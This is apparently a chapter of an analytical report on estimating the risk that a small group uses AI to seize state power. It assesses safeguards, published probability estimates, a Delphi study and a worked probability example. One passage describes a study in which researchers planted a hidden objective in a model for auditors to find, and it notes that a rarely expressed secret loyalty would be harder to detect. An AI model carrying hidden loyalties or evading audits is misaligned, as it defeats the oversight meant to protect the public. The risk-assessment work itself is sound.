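Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to adopt *rules of use* that forbid AI systems from assisting a coup. The rules would apply to senior officials and the developers' own staff as well as customers. A rule might require two people from different offices to approve any use of a model without its normal safeguards, which would make it harder for an executive to act alone. Such rules would also cause delays and some refusals of legitimate work, as at the public health agency. An armed force under attack may find even a short delay unacceptable.

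The report also recommends *audits for secret loyalties*. Independent auditors would examine how a developer trained a model and test whether it secretly favours anyone. In a similar test in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not.

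That result suggests auditors need deep access, which is expensive and increases the risk that someone will steal the model. The researchers had also planted an objective that influenced much of the model's behaviour. A loyalty that rarely affected its behaviour might be much harder to find.

The third proposal is to *share capabilities* among several institutions so that no small group has the only access to the best AI. Courts, legislators and auditors could then check the executive's work with tools as good as its own. The release of Mythos 5.2 shows both the benefit and the danger. According to unwire.hk, some organisations in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months, although Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. If more institutions can find such flaws, they can repair them sooner, but more people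 could also use the flaws in an attack. As with open-weight models, the executive would usually keep the records.

Governments could also buy AI from several suppliers, which would limit what any one of them could do by building a secret loyalty into its systems or threatening to cut off service. But a supplier's refusal would then be less effective, because the government could turn to another. The assessor therefore has to decide whether the greater danger in the country being assessed is a company that controls the government's AI or a president who can replace any company that refuses.

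| Safeguard | Who can switch it off | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislators can repeal it; a president can ignore it if officials comply | Usually, unless the breach is secret |
| Government policy | The department that wrote it | Only if it publishes the change |
| Supplier's contract | The two parties; the government can also change supplier | Yes if the supplier objects in public; probably not if the government quietly breaks the terms |
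| Model refusals | The developer, by retraining; anyone with a copy of an open-weight model | Rarely, without independent tests |
| Staff objections | The employer, by dismissing people or hiding the purpose of their work | Often, if staff can speak safely |
| Embedded evaluators | The company that admits them | Yes, if they may announce that they have lost access |
| White House accord | Any company that signed it | Perhaps if a company withdraws openly; probably not if it stops complying |
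| Rules of use | The leaders who enforce them | Not unless someone outside sees the approvals |
| Audits for secret loyalties | The developer, by refusing or limiting access | Only if someone has to publish the results |
| Shared capabilities | Developers and officials who grant access | Yes, because the institutions would lose their access |

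## Combining the evidence into an estimate

After identifying who could switch off each safeguard, an assessor still has to estimate how likely a small group is to get past them all. Published estimates mostly concern the stronger claim about future AI. They show how people build such estimates and where they can go wrong, but their figures don't apply to the strict claim.

### The 23 per cent estimate

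The most detailed estimate, which nonplus published in November 2026, is a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will control the future. Forethought's newsletter also carried it. The overall figure is based on several routes, each with its own probability.

Both of the largest routes involve a head of government. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Heads of government account for more than half of the total risk, while the routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8 per cent.

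The ranges around these figures are wide. nonplus combined direct gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, though more detailed ones. Such a model can keep someone's probabilities from contradicting one another, but it doesn't make the inputs better informed.

The 23 per cent is also conditional on obedient superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 50 per cent chance that it is obedient if it does. The contribution to the overall risk is then

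0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.069,

or about 7 per cent. The other 70 per cent of cases include every future in which superintelligence never arrives, and the estimate does not cover them. An attempt to take power with today's computing could happen in any of those futures.

### Whether a government can stop a company

The figure for company leaders is low because, as nonplus argues, a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. This also matters for the strict claim. A president already directs the police, so he does not face the same obstacle.

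For the argument to hold, the government has to notice in time, want to act, and be able to. If each of these is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the government stops

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73,

or 73 per cent of attempts. Many of the remaining attempts would fail for other reasons, but the government is a less certain barrier than it first appears.

Ability is probably the strongest of the three, because a government can arrest executives, occupy data centres and cancel contracts. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a mixed example. The government excluded the company from military work but did not make it accept the terms, and one court ruled against the government. However, Anthropic was refusing to supply a service, and judges would have much less reason to protect a company that was trying to overthrow the government.

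Noticing is harder, because officials can see a company's data centres and read its accounts, but a supplier that has hidden a secret loyalty in a ministry's software looks like any other supplier. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, also doubted that checks and balances which evolved to work at human speed would still work against vast AI workforces. This is a serious objection to the 8 per cent figure, which assumes superintelligence, but a weaker one to the strict claim, because a company using today's AI would still need engineers, lawyers and probably soldiers, all of whom work at human speed.

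The government might also not want to stop the company. Ministers may depend on its services or expect to share in its gains, as many members of parliament did with the East India Company. An assessor should therefore separately estimate the chance that a company succeeds against its government and the chance that it succeeds with the government's help.

### The Delphi study

One person's gut estimates may be idiosyncratic, so some researchers ask a large panel. In a *Delphi study*, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons and can change their own. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to famous colleagues.

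*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind, conducted in late 2025 with 272 experts over three rounds. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks from AI was to cause harm by late 2030 at each of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They made each estimate twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before and once assuming that those bodies adopted pragmatic safeguards.

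The researchers listed the centralisation of power fourth among the five most severe risks if nothing changed, behind dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, and ahead of false information. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and competition 16.6 per cent. With safeguards in place, the centralisation of power was one of only five risks to which they still gave more than a 10 per cent chance.

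A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. One expert might have been thinking of a dictatorship and another of a monopoly that overcharged its customers by more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different paths to the same threshold and that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. They also say that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

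The 95 per cent interval for dangerous capabilities is fairly narrow, from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, but it describes only the uncertainty about the panel's average. If most experts share a mistaken assumption, surveying more of them would narrow the interval without making the answer more accurate.

The panel thought AI developers and bodies such as governments and regulators had the most responsibility for dealing with the 24 risks. This makes sense for most of them, but in a self-coup the government itself is trying to take power.

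### Disagreements about what to estimate

Some people who worry about extreme concentration of power are mainly concerned about a head of state, and others about the head of an AI company. Some count only rule by one person or a handful, while others would include a few thousand people with unchecked power. The size limit they choose affects the estimate, since the chance that fewer than 2,500 people end up in control can't be lower than the chance that fewer than 25 do.

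They also disagree about whether anyone has to seize power deliberately. According to Qureshi, Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. Elections would continue but might stop mattering. Someone who expects this would look for slow changes in who influences the government, and might think a coup is unlikely while being very worried about extreme concentration of power.

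Differences in definition explain part of the spread between published figures. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the probability that the world is heading by default for stable autocracy at more than 50 per cent, over twice the figure of 23 per cent. The two estimates may not conflict, because an autocracy could be stable with several hundred people sharing power. The post relies on a simulation in which the time for effective action runs out around 2027, and its author expects to be wrong in specific ways.

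| Estimate | Outcome | AI it has in mind | Figure |
|---|---|---|---:|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence that obeys its controllers | About 23% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from centralised power by late 2030 | Whatever exists by then | Over 10%, even with safeguards |
| *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Stable autocracy | AI that replaces workers quickly | Over 50% |

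### Why these figures do not answer the strict claim

Most of this work is about AI far more capable than today's. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the widespread expectation that leading AI projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade. The Delphi study is closer to the strict claim because it covers only five years. But AI could improve a great deal by 2030, and the experts estimated harm from centralised power, not the chance of anyone taking over a country.

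The published figure of 23 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower limit for this estimate. The AI considered here is weaker, which lowers the probability of a takeover, but the outcome is easier to achieve, which raises it. Staying in office illegally for a year in one small country is much easier than controlling the future of humanity, and presidents have done it without any AI.

The routes also differ in how well they apply to today's computing. An autocrat whose country pulls ahead in AI already controls that country, so that route has little to do with how a group gains control of a state. The partnership between a head of government and an AI company has a much closer equivalent today, because a president can already direct the state's computers and hire a supplier to run them.

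### Estimating the strict claim

An assessor can estimate the strict claim in six steps:

1. Choose a country, a period and an outcome that an outsider could check.
2. Name the controlling group and list its routes, making sure that no single event counts under two of them.
3. Write each route as a chain of steps, and estimate the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded.
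4. Estimate the chance of the same outcome without the computing.
5. Look for causes that affect several steps or routes, and make separate estimates with and without each cause.
6. Write down what evidence would change each number.

Step 4 is easy to forget. Coups succeeded long before computers, so a high probability of a successful self-coup supports the strict claim only if the computing makes a difference to that probability.

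The imaginary small country whose president wants to stay in office illegally can serve as an example. The outcome to estimate is that he starts doing so within the next five years and stays for at least a year. All the probabilities are invented.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Chance | What would change the number |
|---|---:|---|
| The president tries | 10% | He accepts a lost vote, or starts to dispute the limit on his term |
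| His team gains control of the payment and records systems | 80% | Career administrators keep their access, or lose it |
| The systems and the people who run them carry out his orders | 70% | Engineers resign, or staff carry out a smaller illegal order |
| The courts fail to stop him | 50% | Officials obey a ruling against him, or ignore one |
| Enough soldiers act and the rest stand aside | 25% | Commanders publicly defend the constitution, or he replaces them |
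| He stays in office for a year | 60% | A general strike spreads, or opposition leaders go into exile |

Multiplying the six numbers gives

0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.0042,

or about 1 chance in 240.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the army cooperates. If the chance that the soldiers cooperate is 5 per cent instead of 25, the estimate falls to about 0.08 per cent. If it is 75 per cent, the estimate rises to about 1.3 per cent, 15 times as high as in the 5 per cent case. Perfect control of the computers would matter much less. Raising the chance of success in both computing steps to 100 per cent only brings the original estimate to 0.75 per cent, because both were already quite likely to succeed.

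#### How much the computing adds

The calculation so far shows how likely the president is to succeed with the computers, but he might have succeeded anyway. Suppose that without them, the courts would fail to stop him 40 per cent of the time, the soldiers would cooperate 20 per cent of the time, and he would then last a year 50 per cent of the time. He would succeed in

0.40 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.04,

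or 4 per cent of attempts. With the computers under his control, the last three steps in the table give him 7.5 per cent. He has a 56 per cent chance of getting that control (0.80 × 0.70), so computing raises his chance of success by

0.56 × (7.5 − 4.0) = 2.0

percentage points per attempt. This assumes that he is no worse off if he tries to control the computers and fails. Since he has only a 10 per cent chance of trying at all, the computing adds about 0.2 percentage points over the five years.

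It may add more risk by making him more willing to try. If access to the computers raises the chance of an attempt from 10 to 15 per cent, the total effect is about 0.5 percentage points, more than twice as much. An overconfident president could therefore increase the danger even if the software hardly helped him.

The president's opponents can use AI too. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, argues that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists to organise and makes corruption harder to hide. The assessor should therefore not assume that AI raises every probability in the estimate. If AI-assisted opponents cut the president's chance of lasting a year from 60 to 40 per cent, he would succeed in 5 per cent of attempts using the computers he controls, only slightly more than the 4 per cent without any computing.

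#### Causes that affect several steps

If the president is popular, judges may hesitate to rule against him, soldiers are more likely to obey, and fewer people will join a strike. Suppose he has a 50 per cent chance of being popular when the crisis comes. Each of the last three steps has an 80 per cent chance of going his way if he is popular and 20 per cent if he isn't. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. The correct calculation treats the two cases separately:

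0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26.

His chance is 26 per cent, more than double the first answer. This is why the table shows the chance of each step *given* the earlier ones. If the courts have already failed to stop him, he is probably popular or widely feared, so the soldiers are more likely to cooperate than they seemed at the start.

When the assessor adds up routes, a shared cause has the opposite effect. Suppose that a self-coup and a takeover by generals each have a 5 per cent chance. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. But perhaps both can happen only during a war, which has a 10 per cent chance, and each then has a 50 per cent chance. The combined figure is

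0.1 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.075,

or 7.5 per cent. Ignoring shared causes can therefore make a single chain look too unlikely and a set of routes look too likely.

The Delphi results show how large the second error could become. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if nothing changed. Suppose the other six had a 5 per cent chance each. If all 24 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

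1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 0.89,

or 89 per cent. Saeri and colleagues do not make this calculation, and they note that some of their categories overlap. A cyberattack that used a dangerous capability, for example, could belong to two of them.

An assessor can also count the same route twice under different names. If the president threatens to cut off a province's payments through a cloud company, the event could count as either the political or the economic route. The assessor can avoid this by sorting routes by who gives the orders at the end. This example counts as the president's route, even though the company carried out the threat.

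### The objection that the numbers are false precision

Many people distrust any probability for an event that has never happened. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues for this distrust by comparing "P(doom)", a popular name for the chance that AI destroys humanity, with the work of the London merchant John Graunt. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but P(doom) can't be calculated this way because nobody has records of worlds that did or did not survive AI.

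The objection applies to much of the worked example too. There is no list of presidents who have attempted self-coups with modern AI, so the 70 per cent chance that the systems and their staff obey is a guess. Multiplying six guesses makes the answer look more scientific than it is. The assessor can also lower the result just by dividing a route into more steps, since ten steps that each seem 90 per cent likely give a combined chance of only 35 per cent.

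Refusing to give a number does not remove the guesses, however. Suppose a backup payment system, outside the president's reach, would cost the country $10 million and would certainly prevent a self-coup that would do $10 billion of damage. On those figures alone, the system is worth buying if the chance of a successful self-coup is above

$10 million / $10 billion = 0.1%.

If a finance minister says the risk is too speculative to estimate, but refuses to pay for the system because it isn't worth the money, she is implicitly estimating the chance at below 0.1 per cent without explaining how she reached that figure.

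The minister needs only a reason to think that the probability is above or below 0.1 per cent, not a precise figure. In the example, it is above 0.1 per cent if the soldiers have a 25 per cent chance of cooperating and below it if they have a 5 per cent chance. An assessor who reported only "0.42 per cent" would hide this. A range from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 80 would be more useful, with a note that nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about whether the soldiers would cooperate.

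Some of the steps can also be checked, roughly as Graunt's figures could. Historians have records of hundreds of coup attempts, including the 471 that Singh studied, and court records show how often governments obeyed rulings against them. An assessor can start from those frequencies and adjust them for the country in question. There is almost no record of whether engineers and AI systems would carry out a plainly illegal order, so the estimate for that step needs a much wider range.
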